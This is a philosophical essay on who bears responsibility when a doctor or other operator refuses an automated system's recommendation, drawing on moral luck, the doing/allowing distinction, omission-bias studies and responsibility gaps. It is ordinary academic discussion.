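Kempt and Nagel (2022), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, treat two doctors who disagree about a diagnosis as peers, meaning people whose opinions on the question deserve equal weight. Each has a reason to become less confident when the other disagrees. They can compare reasons, and one may persuade the other, or they may decide that they need another test.

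Kempt and Nagel argue that a doctor cannot have a disagreement of this kind with an opaque system. It may be very accurate, but she cannot ask it to defend its diagnosis or persuade it that it has missed something. She could adjust its settings until the output looked sensible to her, but then it would no longer be a check on her opinion. Software that lists which features influenced the result helps only a little, since the doctor needs her own medical assumptions to interpret the list.

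A doctor who disagrees with the system cannot ignore it, because its accuracy is evidence that she is wrong, but she also cannot rebut its diagnosis, because she does not know the reasons for it. Kempt and Nagel conclude that the burden of proof shifts to her, so she must justify her diagnosis while the system's needs no justification. They mention an opposing view that the burden does not shift, because the doctor's job was always to weigh uncertain information and take responsibility for the decision.

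One proposed solution is a "rule of disagreement", under which a doctor must get a second opinion from another doctor if the system contradicts her diagnosis, but can go ahead if it agrees. A doctor who follows the rule has at least tested her reasons on someone who can challenge them, which makes her harder to blame if she still refuses and the patient dies.

Kempt and Nagel support the rule with an analogy. A doctor asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion. He gives a different diagnosis, but dies before they can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel hold that she should not simply adopt his diagnosis, because he can no longer take responsibility for it. They seem right about responsibility, but it doesn't follow that she should give his opinion less weight. If he was usually right when they disagreed, his death doesn't make this diagnosis less likely to be right. The patient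 has good reason to want her to take it seriously, even if nobody can explain it.

Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, raise other difficulties with the rule. A second opinion takes time, which an emergency may not allow, and the second doctor may recommend yet another treatment. The rule also assumes that agreement is safe, although the doctor and the system can both be wrong. A doctor who makes a careless diagnosis and refuses to look further because the system happened to confirm it is as careless as she would have been without that confirmation.

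### The broken leg

Lange's condition about novel evidence does not specify how strong the evidence must be. One of Meehl's examples helps to answer this. As Recht retells it, an actuarial table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should expect him to stay at home.

A 90% chance that the table's answer is right means odds of 9 to 1 in its favour. New evidence changes those odds according to its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the evidence is when the other answer is right than when the table's answer is right. Dividing 9 by this ratio gives the new odds. If a mistake in either direction would be equally bad, a person should depart from the table only when her independent evidence favours the other answer by more than 9 to 1.

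Suppose that somebody follows Glotz for 1,000 Fridays and gets these (invented) results:

| What the observer knows | Glotz goes to the cinema | Glotz stays at home | Total Fridays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| His leg is in a cast | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| He has a headache | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Neither | 839 | 70 | 909 |
| All Fridays | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Glotz's leg is in a cast on 10 of the 100 Fridays when he stays at home, but on one of the 900 when he goes to the cinema. The likelihood ratio is 90, so a cast turns odds of 9 to 1 that he will go into odds of 10 to 1 that he won't. He has a headache on 20% of his Fridays at home and about 6.7% of his Fridays at the cinema, a ratio of 3. A headache is therefore evidence that he will stay at home, but the odds are still 3 to 1 that he will go.

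An observer who always follows the table will be right on 900 Fridays. If she departs from it only when his leg is in a cast, she will be right on 909. But if she also departs from it whenever he has a headache, she will be right on only 869. By treating headaches like broken legs, she loses more than she gained from noticing the cast. She may not realise this, because she can remember 20 Fridays when she spotted a headache and correctly predicted that he would stay at home.

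Meehl, as quoted by Recht, held that when a clinician says a case is different, the rational response is to find out how often he is right when he says so, and to ignore him if he is right less often than the table. Meehl concluded that "always the actuary will have the final word". A doctor who knows from her results that her exceptions usually fail therefore has little excuse for making another on the same grounds, while a doctor with no record of her results may be overconfident without having had much chance to find out.

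The evidence must also be independent of the information the system has already used. If the system used the patient's age to estimate his risk, a doctor who refuses drug A because the patient is 80 is counting his age twice. Her impression that he is frail adds something only if he is frailer than one would expect from the rest of his record.

The threshold of 9 to 1 changes when one mistake is worse than the other. The required ratio is then 9 multiplied by the harm of wrongly refusing and divided by the harm of wrongly following. If wrongly following is three times as harmful, evidence that favours the other answer by more than 3 to 1 is enough to justify refusing.

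The same reasoning applies to the two drugs. Suppose the doctor suspects that the patient had an earlier reaction to drug A but is not sure. If he did, his risk of death is 20% with drug A and 10% with drug B. If he did not, it is 6% with drug A and 10% with drug B. Refusing drug A is therefore better if 10p > 4(1 − p), where p is the probability that he had the reaction. This is true when p is above about 29%, so she can reasonably refuse drug A even if she thinks he probably never had the reaction.

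Even so, a vague suspicion may not be enough. Suppose that one patient in 50 has had the reaction, and that this patient remembers "feeling odd" after some tablets. If 60% of patients who have had the reaction would report something like this, and 10% of other patients would too, the probability that he has had it rises from 2% to only about 11%. That is too low to justify refusing drug A, but high enough to justify a telephone call to his family doctor. If she had time to call but refused drug A without doing so, she is to blame for not checking, even if he turns out to have had the reaction.

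A second opinion can also make the doctors' view more likely to be right than the system's. Suppose again that the system is right 90% of the time and each doctor 80%, and that the two options were initially equally likely to be right. One doctor's opinion has a likelihood ratio of 4, less than the system's 9. If a colleague independently reaches the same view, their combined ratio is 16, so the odds are 16 to 9 in the doctors' favour, a probability of 64%. Kempt and Nagel's rule can therefore be defended on grounds of accuracy as well as responsibility. But the colleague must form her opinion before hearing the first doctor's, and her agreement adds much less if both learned the same habit from the same teacher.

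### Refusing because of different values

The calculation assumes that the doctor and the system are answering the same question, which is not always true. Pozzi and colleagues imagine a 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding in the stomach or gut. A system recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The patient's physician, Dr Parker, prefers to monitor him without treatment, because he is stable and bad experiences with these drugs have made him afraid of bleeding.

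Pozzi and colleagues distinguish several possible sources of this disagreement. Dr Parker has evidence that the system lacks, since she can see and talk to the patient. The disagreement may also come from giving different weight to shared evidence, such as an earlier bleed. Or it may come from different values. Both recommendations are cautious, but the system's guards against the clot and Dr Parker's guards against bleeding.

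An accuracy record can help with the first two, but it cannot show which danger the patient should prefer to face. If he understands both risks and fears bleeding more, Dr Parker can reasonably refuse the full dose even if she accepts all the system's probabilities. A doctor can also reasonably refuse drug A because her patient dreads nerve pain, but she is to blame if she merely assumed that he did. Neither doctor is rejecting the prediction, so Dawes's demand for the best available prediction does not count against them.

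Pozzi and colleagues also point out that Dr Parker could do something between obeying the system and ignoring it, such as reconsidering and prescribing a short course of blood thinners. They oppose a standard procedure for every disagreement because the sources of disagreement vary so much. This is good advice for doctors, but it makes blame harder to assess afterwards. With no procedure to define what a reasonable doctor would have done, a committee or jury has to decide for itself, usually when it already knows that the patient died.

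### Two identical refusals and one death

Suppose two doctors give drug B out of habit, without looking at the screen. Their patients have the same condition and risks. One patient dies and the other recovers. Both doctors acted unreasonably, so both deserve some blame, but it is less clear whether the doctor whose patient died deserves more.

Thomas Nagel (not Kempt's co-author) discusses cases like this in *Moral Luck*, his reply to Bernard Williams's 1976 paper of the same name. The difference between the doctors is resultant luck, meaning luck in how a choice turns out. Nagel starts from the principle that people deserve moral judgement only for what they can control. Both doctors could have looked at the screen, but neither could control whether her patient would be the one in ten who died. The principle therefore supports blaming them equally.

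There is also a practical case for equal blame. If 1,000 doctors give drug B out of habit, a hospital that blames only those whose patients die will leave about 900 to do the same again. Some may take their patients' recovery as proof that they were right to ignore the system.

One objection to this view is that people ordinarily blame others more when things turn out badly. In one of Nagel's examples, a drunk driver swerves onto the pavement. If nobody is there, he is guilty of a driving offence, but if he kills a pedestrian, he may be guilty of manslaughter. The difference in ratings that Baron and Hershey found might be a simple error of judgement, but a distinction so deeply rooted in criminal law and everyday morality is harder to dismiss.

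Nagel also shows that the principle of control, applied consistently, threatens to leave nothing for which anyone is to blame. A third doctor might have the same habit but have been on holiday that week. She would have given drug B too, and only luck kept her from having to decide. A fourth doctor never acquired the habit, because her first supervisor happened to insist that she read every screen. If luck must not affect blame, it is hard to see why the third doctor should escape it, or why the fourth should get credit for her training. Nagel did not think this was a reason to abandon the principle, and he regarded the problem as unsolved.

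In reply, Michael Zimmerman, who holds that people ought to do what is best in expectation, distinguishes how much a person is to blame from how many things she is to blame for. The doctor whose patient died is to blame for a careless refusal and a death, and the other doctor only for a careless refusal, but both are equally blameworthy. He also accepts that someone like the doctor on holiday can be just as blameworthy because of what she would freely have done, even though there is no act or result to blame her for. This is consistent, but few people would think it fair to blame a doctor for a decision she never had to make.

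A less radical reply is that blame requires control over the judgement, but not over everything that led to it. The doctor on holiday made no judgement, so there is nothing to blame her for. Critics can ask why luck before a judgement should affect blame when luck after it should not. A reasonable answer is that blame concerns how a person responds to the reasons she has. Her circumstances determine those reasons, but the result comes only after she has responded to them.

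Defenders of equal blame can also explain why the death seems to matter. A death often brings a careless refusal to light, and when investigators know little else, it is some evidence that the doctor was careless. It adds no evidence once they know that the two refusals were identical. The doctor whose patient died also owes his family an explanation and may feel the agent-regret that Williams described, but on their view she does not deserve more blame.

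These replies do not fully account for the criminal law, which punishes a careless driver more severely if he kills someone and does not merely expect more of him afterwards. Someone who believes in equal blame must say either that this is unjust or that there is another reason for it, such as the difficulty of detecting carelessness that harms nobody. The replies are more convincing for a hospital that has records of both refusals. To treat the two doctors equally, it would have to review refusals whether or not the patients died, and have reviewers judge each decision before learning the result.

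## The view that letting harm happen differs from causing it

The doctor who gave drug B did something to her patient, but people can also refuse a recommendation by leaving things as they are. Suppose two patients need a ventilator and the hospital has only one. The patient in bed 1 is already using it and has a 30% chance of survival. The patient in bed 2 has just arrived and would have an 80% chance with it. Each will certainly die without it. The system recommends moving the ventilator to bed 2, but the doctor leaves it where it is. The patient in bed 2 dies that night, and the patient in bed 1 dies a week later.

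Across 1,000 such refusals, about 500 more patients would die than if the doctors had moved the ventilators. The doctor may still say that she killed nobody. Illness killed the patient in bed 2, and she could have saved him only by killing the patient in bed 1. She is relying on the view that causing harm is harder to justify than letting it happen, and that a person who refuses to cause a recommended harm is therefore not responsible for the greater harm that follows.

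### Jim and the captives

Bernard Williams gives the best-known example of such a refusal in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*. Jim arrives in a small South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty people as a warning to other protesters. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim, as an honoured guest, kills the other one himself. If Jim refuses, a soldier named Pedro will kill all twenty. The captives beg Jim to accept.

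Under utilitarianism, which judges acts by how much happiness they produce, Jim should shoot. Williams objects that the theory also makes this answer look obvious. He attributes this to consequentialism, the broader family of theories on which only states of affairs have value in the end. If that is so, it cannot matter whether Jim causes a death or fails to prevent it. Williams calls the result negative responsibility, meaning that a person who voluntarily holds back, knowing that the outcome will be worse than if he acted, is responsible for the worse outcome. By that standard, the doctor is as responsible for the death in bed 2 as she would be for a death she caused.

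Williams replies that this leaves out Pedro, who will kill the twenty people if Jim refuses. Jim's refusal does not make Pedro shoot, and the captain would be lying if he said that Jim had left him no alternative. Williams thinks each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. Under a theory that denies this, other people's plans can dictate what Jim must do, however deeply he is committed to not killing. Williams calls that an attack on Jim's integrity.

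Williams tests the idea on George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons. George is offered a job developing them, and if he turns it down, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Williams thinks it would be wrong to tell George to accept, but he thinks the utilitarian is probably right about Jim. He also doubts that the distinction between action and inaction can settle such cases, because it is unclear and breaks down in hard ones. He relies mainly on the difference between a person's own projects and someone else's.

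His argument therefore does little to defend the doctor, because no other person does the harm in her case, as Pedro does in his. It fits a judge better. Suppose a system recommends detaining a defendant, the judge releases him, and he assaults a stranger. Detention would have harmed the defendant, and the assault was the defendant's project, not the judge's. When a disease causes the harm, the person who refused the recommendation has to rely on the distinction between doing and allowing harm itself.

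### The consequentialist's reply

The best reply to Williams starts from the captives' point of view. If Jim refuses, they will all die. If he accepts and picks his victim at random, each has a 1 in 20 chance of dying. Even the person he shoots is no worse off, because Pedro would have shot him anyway. All twenty have good reason to want Jim to accept, so it is hard to see for whose sake he would be refusing. He might seem merely squeamish, letting nineteen more people die to avoid killing anyone himself.

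Williams answers that the charge of squeamishness assumes what it is meant to prove. Jim's horror at the offer expresses his belief that killing is wrong. Only someone who already sees the situation as a utilitarian does would treat that horror as just an unpleasant feeling to be weighed against nineteen lives. This answers the charge of squeamishness but not the captives' argument, which does not depend on Jim's feelings.

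However, the captives' argument does not carry over easily to the ventilator. Moving the ventilator would take away the 30% chance of survival that the patient in bed 1 has, so he has a reason to object that Jim's victim, who would die either way, lacks. A consequentialist could reply that before they fell ill, both men would have preferred a hospital that gives its ventilators to the patients most likely to survive, since neither knew which bed he would be in. That is a good argument for adopting the policy in advance, but a weaker one to give the man in bed 1 if nobody adopted it.

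Negative responsibility is also a more modest claim than it sounds. Williams notes that "responsibility" here comes simply from being able to reflect on what one ought to do and to decide. A consequentialist can hold that Jim must count all twenty deaths when he decides, and still blame Pedro far more than Jim. *Killing and Starving to Death* goes further and argues that letting people die is just as bad as killing them, though it admits this may at first seem wildly implausible.

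### Starting a fatal sequence

In *Killing and Letting Die*, the philosopher Philippa Foot defends the distinction with two rescue cases. In one, you are driving to save five people from the incoming tide when you hear that a man elsewhere also needs help, but the five will die if you stop for him. In the other, a man is trapped on the narrow road to the beach, and you can reach the five only by driving over him. In both cases, one person dies if you save the five, yet most people think you may leave the first man to die but may not run over the second.

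Foot explains this difference in terms of the sequence of events that led to a death, which is what a coroner identifies when he says what somebody died of. A person is the agent of the death if she started that sequence, or kept it going when it would otherwise have stopped. She allows the death if she fails to stop a sequence that began without her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Foot also counts removing an obstacle to such a sequence as allowing harm.

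Foot thinks the difference matters because people have two kinds of rights. A right against interference gives others a negative duty to leave a person alone, and a right to goods or services gives them a positive duty to help. Interfering with someone usually takes more justification than withholding help. Saving the five people on the beach therefore justifies not helping the first man, but it doesn't justify killing the second.

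Foot accepts that a person may sometimes divert a deadly threat, for example by switching a runaway tram away from five people and onto a track where it will kill one. She distinguishes this from starting a new threat, so a person may divert a flood towards fewer people but may not start a flood to put out a fire. On her account, someone who refuses a recommendation to divert a danger cannot defend the refusal simply by saying that following the recommendation would have meant killing someone.

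Foot's account also undermines the doctor's defence. She says that turning off a respirator may be called killing but seems morally no different from allowing someone to die, and that the moral problems would be the same if the machine had to be turned on every morning. If so, moving the ventilator would have allowed the patient in bed 1 to die, just as leaving it allowed the patient in bed 2 to die. The doctor was then choosing which of two patients to save, not refusing to kill, and she chose the one less likely to live.

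### Acting, and acting through things

Warren Quinn's *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (1989) gives an account more favorable to the doctor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quinn holds that a person's agency in a harm is positive if her most direct contribution to it is an action, and negative if it is a failure to act. Since removing a barrier is an action, Quinn classes it as doing harm. On this account, moving the ventilator would count as harming the patient in bed 1, so the doctor had a strong reason not to do it.

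Quinn adds that a person can do harm through an object. Suppose you are on a train, on your way to save people from drowning, when you see someone tied to the track ahead. You could stop the train, but you let it run because you want to reach them. Quinn holds that you kill the person on the track, because the train's movement counts as your action. If you let it run for some other reason, and would not have minded somebody else stopping it, you only let the person die.

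Quinn also argues that the distinction matters because it gives people a real say over their own bodies. If others could injure or kill a person whenever they stood to gain more than he would lose, his body would belong to the community, to use as best served everyone's interests. The philosopher Frances Howard-Snyder objects that this argument does not single out harm by action. Society could, for instance, also give people some say by protecting their rights over only the upper halves of their bodies.

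### Imposing on what belongs to someone else

Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, tries to justify the distinction between causing harm and letting it happen. In her main example, a poisonous snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he gets to hospital at once. In one version, a boulder is rolling towards a trapped man named Victor. Bob could block it with his car, but then he would not reach the hospital in time, so he drives on. In another, the boulder is blocking Bob's road, and he pushes it down the slope, where it kills Victor. Bob seems entitled to drive on but not to push the boulder.

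Woollard explains the difference by asking who imposes on whom. When Bob pushes the boulder, he starts a chain of events that reaches Victor's body, which she calls causal imposition. If morality required Bob to use his car to save Victor, Victor's need would give him a claim on something that belongs to Bob, which she calls normative imposition. For anything, even his own body, to belong to a person, he needs some protection against both. Others must not normally damage it, and he must not normally have to hand it over whenever they need it more. A rule that forbids doing harm but permits allowing it gives him that protection, while a rule about the upper halves of bodies would not.

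Woollard's account also covers removing a barrier. If Bob's own car is already in the boulder's path and he drives it away, he merely allows Victor's death. If the car is Victor's, Bob does harm by driving it away, because he removes Victor's own protection. So it matters to her account whose ventilator the doctor would be moving. If the patient in bed 1 brought it from home, taking it would be doing him harm. If it is the hospital's, he has it only because he needs it, and for Woollard that does not make it his, so a doctor who moved it on the hospital's behalf would be withdrawing help.

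In *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, McMahan (1993) reaches a similar result by asking whether the aid depends on the provider continuing to contribute. A hospital has to keep supplying power and staff to a ventilator, so removing it is letting the patient die. Other philosophers treat removing a barrier as a separate category, easier to justify than doing harm but harder to justify than allowing it. Even on that view, the doctor's reason for leaving the ventilator in bed 1 is weaker than she thought.

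### Bennett's and Kagan's objections

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett thinks that once people understand the distinction between causing harm and letting it happen, they will see that it has no moral importance in itself. In two of his cases, one person pushes a vehicle down a slope and over a cliff, and another fails to put a rock in front of a vehicle that is already rolling. Almost anything else the first person might have done would have left the vehicle safe, while almost anything else the second might have done would have let it crash. Bennett thinks the whole difference is that a person makes something happen if most of the ways she could have behaved would have avoided it, and lets it happen if most would not. It is hard to see why the number of alternatives should make a harm any better or worse.

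On Bennett's view, killing usually seems worse than letting someone die because people can usually avoid killing easily, whereas saving someone often takes effort. He sees no moral difference if avoiding the harm would have been equally easy in both cases. Moving the ventilator might have taken the doctor five minutes. Bennett also says that only "a muddle" could make "I could have prevented it, but I did not" seem like "I had nothing to do with it".

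Quinn replies with a case in which Henry must keep still to avoid setting off a motion detector that would trigger an explosion and kill Bill. Most of Henry's possible movements would kill Bill, so on Bennett's account Henry merely allows Bill's death if he waves his arm. Most people would say that Henry kills Bill, so Bennett's definition seems not to capture the distinction people actually use.

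Shelly Kagan argues that defining the distinction by what would have happened otherwise also fails. On one definition, a person does harm if it would not have happened had he never existed. A king refuses to feed his younger brother, who has squandered his inheritance, and the brother starves. Had the king never existed, his brother would have inherited the throne and lived, so this definition wrongly counts the king as having killed him. On another definition, a person does harm if it would not have happened had he behaved differently. An onlooker who refuses to save a drowning woman then counts as having drowned her, and the distinction between doing harm and allowing it disappears. Bennett and Kagan conclude that no definition can both match people's judgements and explain why the difference matters.

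Woollard's account is a good answer to this challenge because it does some of both, but it has the drawback of making whether somebody does harm depend partly on what belongs to whom. The doctor cannot settle who was entitled to the ventilator by saying that moving it would have been killing, because she has to know who was entitled to it before she can say that.

### Four kinds of refusal

A system may recommend doing or withholding something, and a person may refuse by acting or by doing nothing. The table gives a medical example of each combination.

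| | The doctor refuses by leaving things alone | The doctor refuses by acting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The system recommends acting** | It recommends moving the ventilator to bed 2. She leaves it in bed 1, and the patient in bed 2 dies. *Allowing* | It recommends drug A. She gives drug B, and the patient dies. *Allowing if the illness kills him, doing if drug B does* |
| **The system recommends holding back** | It recommends withholding the next dose of morphine, which a pump will deliver automatically. She lets the pump run, and the dose stops the patient's breathing. *Doing, if she wants the pump to run* | It recommends not operating. She operates, and the patient bleeds to death. *Doing* |

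The clearest case of causing harm is a surgeon who operates against an automated recommendation and whose patient bleeds and dies. The patient would not have bled if she had left him alone, and she started the sequence that killed him. She cannot say that she only declined a recommendation, because she declined it by operating.

The distinction is harder to apply to the two drugs, because the risks of 6% and 10% do not show what the patients die of. If drug B controls the illness less well, the doctor failed to stop a harm she did not start, even though she gave an injection. If drug B damages the heart, she caused the harm herself. An inquiry would need to know the cause of death to decide which had happened, but most people would not expect her blame to depend on it.

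The morphine pump resembles Quinn's train. If the doctor lets the pump run because she wants the patient free of pain, it serves her purpose, and on Quinn's account she kills him even though she does nothing. If she misses the alert because she is busy with another patient, she only lets him die.

If a doctor started the pump herself and doesn't stop it, she is also letting her own earlier act become a killing. Philosophers imagine someone who has poisoned a teapot and can still warn the person about to drink from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Jason Hanna's judgement that the poisoner must give the warning even if she could save five strangers from drowning instead. But she may not run over an unconscious person to deliver it, even if five people are about to drink. Failing to warn them therefore seems worse than ordinarily allowing harm but not as bad as doing harm.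 Similarly, a doctor who set up a pump has a stronger duty to stop it than a passing colleague does.

A person who refuses a recommendation may be causing harm or allowing it, and whether they stay still does not determine which. The distinction may help someone who refused a recommendation to take away a patient's own ventilator, but it counts against a surgeon who operated despite a recommendation not to. It therefore cannot excuse refusals in general.

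### Whether a recommendation changes the default

Someone might object that the system's recommendation changes what counts as leaving things alone. If a hospital expects its doctors to follow the system, a doctor who does nothing when the system recommends treatment has departed from the expected course.

On Foot's account, a recommendation alone does not turn allowing harm into causing it. The patient in bed 2 was dying of his illness both before and after the system gave its advice. If advice could do that, a developer could turn thousands of bystanders into killers by sending them a message that recommended donating to famine relief.

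A refusal is harder to classify if the recommendation takes effect automatically. Suppose staff will move the ventilator at noon unless the doctor cancels the order, and she cancels it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kamm holds that the baseline is normally what would happen if the person did not intervene. The patient in bed 2 would then have had the ventilator, so cancelling looks like doing harm. But one of McMahan's examples points the other way. Your accountant misunderstands you and is about to give a tenth of your income to a starving village, and you telephone to stop him. Your call leaves the villagers worse off, but you have still only declined to help them. The doctor's cancellation resembles the telephone call, because the help had not yet reached bed 2. It would also be odd if whether she killed the patient or merely let him die depended on whether the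 system required her to cancel the order or confirm it.

Settled expectations might change the default even if a button cannot. Foot points out that an actor who fails to turn up generally spoils the performance rather than merely allowing it to be spoiled, presumably because everyone was relying on him. Woollard's later book uses "normal presuppositions" to help decide whether something that did not happen is part of a harmful sequence. A reviewer objects in *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015) that her use of this idea seems to leave out some clear cases of doing harm. The idea also makes the answer depend on local habits, because on a ward where everyone ignores the alarms, nobody would presuppose that a doctor will respond to one.

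In *The New Trolley Problem*, Woollard discusses driverless cars and argues that the way this distinction applies to people who design and use machines depends partly on norms that societies have not yet set. The same may be true of medical recommendations. If every hospital in a country moved ventilators between patients on a system's advice, and patients relied on that, a doctor who left a ventilator in place could come to be seen as taking it from the patient the system had chosen.

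A recommendation changes what the doctor knows. Negative responsibility, as Williams defines it, applies to people who know that a worse outcome will follow if they do not act. Before the doctor read the screen, she may not have known that the patient in bed 2 had an 80% chance. Afterwards she cannot claim ignorance, whether her refusal counts as causing harm or allowing it.

### Duties that come with a role

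A doctor who lets her own patient die cannot defend herself by saying that she did nothing. James Rachels gave a well-known example of two men who each want a young cousin dead. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels thought Jones was just as bad as Smith, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Foot accepts that the two may be equally bad but rejects the conclusion. Charity and the special duty of care owed to children gave Jones a positive duty to save the boy, and he broke it. Someone with no such duty, or with five other people to save, might not have done wrong by leaving him.

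A doctor has a similar duty to her patients. If the system recommends an antibiotic for a patient's infection, and she gives him nothing and he dies, the infection killed him, but it was her job to treat it. A visitor who happened to see the recommendation would have had no duty to treat the patient, although he should have told someone.

Quinn argues that although the doctrine requires less justification for letting harm happen than for causing it, a person who has no justification is not therefore less to blame. The police need less justification than an ordinary citizen to enter a home, but an unjustified police break-in is, if anything, worse. Likewise, if the doctor had no good reason to withhold the antibiotic, it is little defense that she withheld it rather than poisoning the patient.

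The ventilator case is harder because the doctor has the same duty to both patients and can save only one. The answer depends on whether moving the ventilator, as recommended, would be killing or only withdrawing help, rather than on how we classify her failure to move it. If it would only be withdrawing help, her duties do not favour the patient in bed 1, and the difference between 30% and 80% is a strong reason to move it. If it would be killing, her duty to the patient in bed 2 may not be enough to justify it, just as saving five people did not justify driving over the man on the road.

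### Omission bias

"Omission bias" is psychologists' term for the tendency to judge a harmful action more severely than a failure to act that does as much harm or more. Starr, Malle and Williams (2021), in *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, summarise earlier experiments in which a repairman or a robot could divert a rail car, killing one person to save several. In the first, participants blamed both the repairman and the robot more for diverting the car than for leaving it alone, even though more people died when it was left alone. In a later study, participants blamed mechanical-looking robots more for not acting.

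Starr and colleagues tested whether people judge advice in the same way. They told 555 people, recruited online, about four miners in a runaway train that would hit a wall. A repairman could switch the train onto a side rail, where it would kill one miner, and he asked an assistant for an opinion. Depending on their group, participants read that the assistant was a human or a robot, and that it advised him to switch the train or not to. They then rated how much blame the assistant deserved, from 0 to 10. The researchers excluded many answers, including those of the 39% of participants in the robot groups who rejected the idea of blaming a robot, which left 71 to 77 people in each group.

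| | Average blame for advising the switch | Average blame for advising against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human assistant | 3.30 | 3.39 |
| Robot assistant | 4.16 | 5.26 |

People blamed human assistants about equally whether they advised for or against the switch. They seemed to blame robots more for advising against it, but the evidence was inconclusive. There was much stronger evidence that people trusted assistants more when they advised the switch, with an average rating of 4.66 on a scale from 0 to 7, compared with 3.92 when they advised against it. Observers may therefore want an adviser to recommend the sacrifice and still blame the person who carries it out. This comparison is tentative because the ratings of advisers and the ratings of people who acted came from different groups.

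Both critics and defenders of the distinction would predict these findings. If doing harm really is harder to justify than letting it happen, people should blame it more. The findings therefore do not show that the distinction is a mistake, and calling the pattern a bias assumes that the critics are right.

Critics have a better argument based on the effects of wording. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two plans for a disease expected to kill 600. When told that under one plan "200 people will be saved", 72% preferred it to a gamble, but only 22% did when told that under the same plan "400 people will die". People seem to mind a loss more than a missed gain, and the wording changes which of the two they see. The philosophers Tamara Horowitz and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argue that judgements about doing and allowing may come from this same tendency and may be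 just as unreliable.

Kamm answers with a case in which you are driving five healthy people to hospital for an antidote, because poisonous snakes will soon overrun the town, and one healthy person is blocking the road. Death would be a loss for any of the six, so a preference for avoiding losses favours saving the five, but running over the one still seems wrong. Quinn's and Woollard's arguments start from what it takes for a person's body to be his own, so they do not depend on survey answers either.

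The experiments give more reason to distrust people's sense of whether an unusual case involves causing harm or letting it happen. The philosopher Camilla Colombo suggests that the distinction is a useful rule of thumb in standard cases but less reliable in unusual or thinly described ones. The doctor can check her own reaction by imagining that both patients arrived together and nobody was using the ventilator. Hardly anyone would then give it to the patient with a 30% chance. Her refusal seems more defensible only because the ventilator is already in use at bed 1, and Foot, McMahan and Woollard all give reasons to think that moving a ventilator that belongs to the hospital would not be killing.

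## The view that designers and institutions bear the loss

Before the doctor sees "drug A" on her screen, other people have made many decisions that shape hers. The developer chose whether to show the two risks of death beside the recommendation. The hospital bought the system, set how many warnings it issues, and determined whether she had one minute or ten to decide. On the fourth view, the people who made these choices are often responsible for the loss that follows her refusal.

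Most writers who defend this view were thinking of cases where a machine causes harm and a person gets the blame. In the drug example the system gave good advice, so responsibility depends on how the developer and the hospital presented that advice to her.

### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person meets the usual conditions of blame. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) begins with ordinary products. If a man burns down his house while using a candle properly, he is responsible, because he knew what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

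Machines that learn fit neither case. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office block and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses an important meeting. Nobody in the building set the lift to do this, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) reduces the argument to two premises: people cannot adequately control or predict some learning systems, and a person is responsible for what a system does only if they can adequately control or predict it. It follows that nobody is responsible for some of the harm such systems do.

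The argument does not fit the doctor well, because she chose drug B herself. But a system that learns can deprive her of knowledge she needs. Suppose that last year it was right about patients with kidney disease 60% of the time, while she was right 80% of the time. She kept careful records and learned to refuse its advice about these patients. In March the system learned from new data and its accuracy rose to 95%, but the screen did not show this. In April she refused its advice about another patient with kidney disease, and the patient died. She acted on the best evidence she had. If nobody could have known about the improvement, there may be nobody to blame. If the developer's staff measured it but did not tell the hospital, there is no gap in responsibility, because they should have.

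Some philosophers deny that responsibility gaps exist. According to Lang and colleagues, some of these philosophers trace responsibility back to whoever handed the task to the system. Others argue that if a system meets an accepted standard, nobody is wronged by its remaining errors, just as a factory can meet its standard even though 2.5% of its goods are defective.

This second argument can also protect people who refuse. In the earlier example of 1,000 choices, the doctor did better than the system by refusing only where she had extra information, although five of her 40 refusals were wrong. A hospital that wants the 35 good refusals has to accept the five bad ones. Since it benefits from the policy, it has good reason to bear the loss from those five. Matthias notes that societies already use taxes and insurance to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

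### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, applies the term to a human operator who absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over, and so protects the technology.

In one of her main examples, operators overrode an automatic safety system. In March 1979, workers trying to clear a blocked pipe at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally cut off part of its water supply. The reactor shut down and emergency pumps started automatically, as designed. But a relief valve stuck open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the reactor's water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core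 melted.

A journalist later said that if the operators had not intervened, "the plant would have saved itself". Elish accepts that they made the accident worse. She objects that journalists focused on the operators and said too little about the designers who gave them misleading instruments, and the managers who had known about the pipe for weeks but kept the reactor running.

Poor design can also make a correct warning hard to believe. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. One of them pulled the nose up, and a synthetic voice called out "stall", meaning that the wings were losing lift. The pilots needed to lower the nose, but it rose so far that the computer treated its readings as invalid and the voice stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the voice started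 again. The plane crashed, killing all 228 people on board. The pilots had failed to act on a correct warning, but the designers had built one that sounded when they did the right thing.

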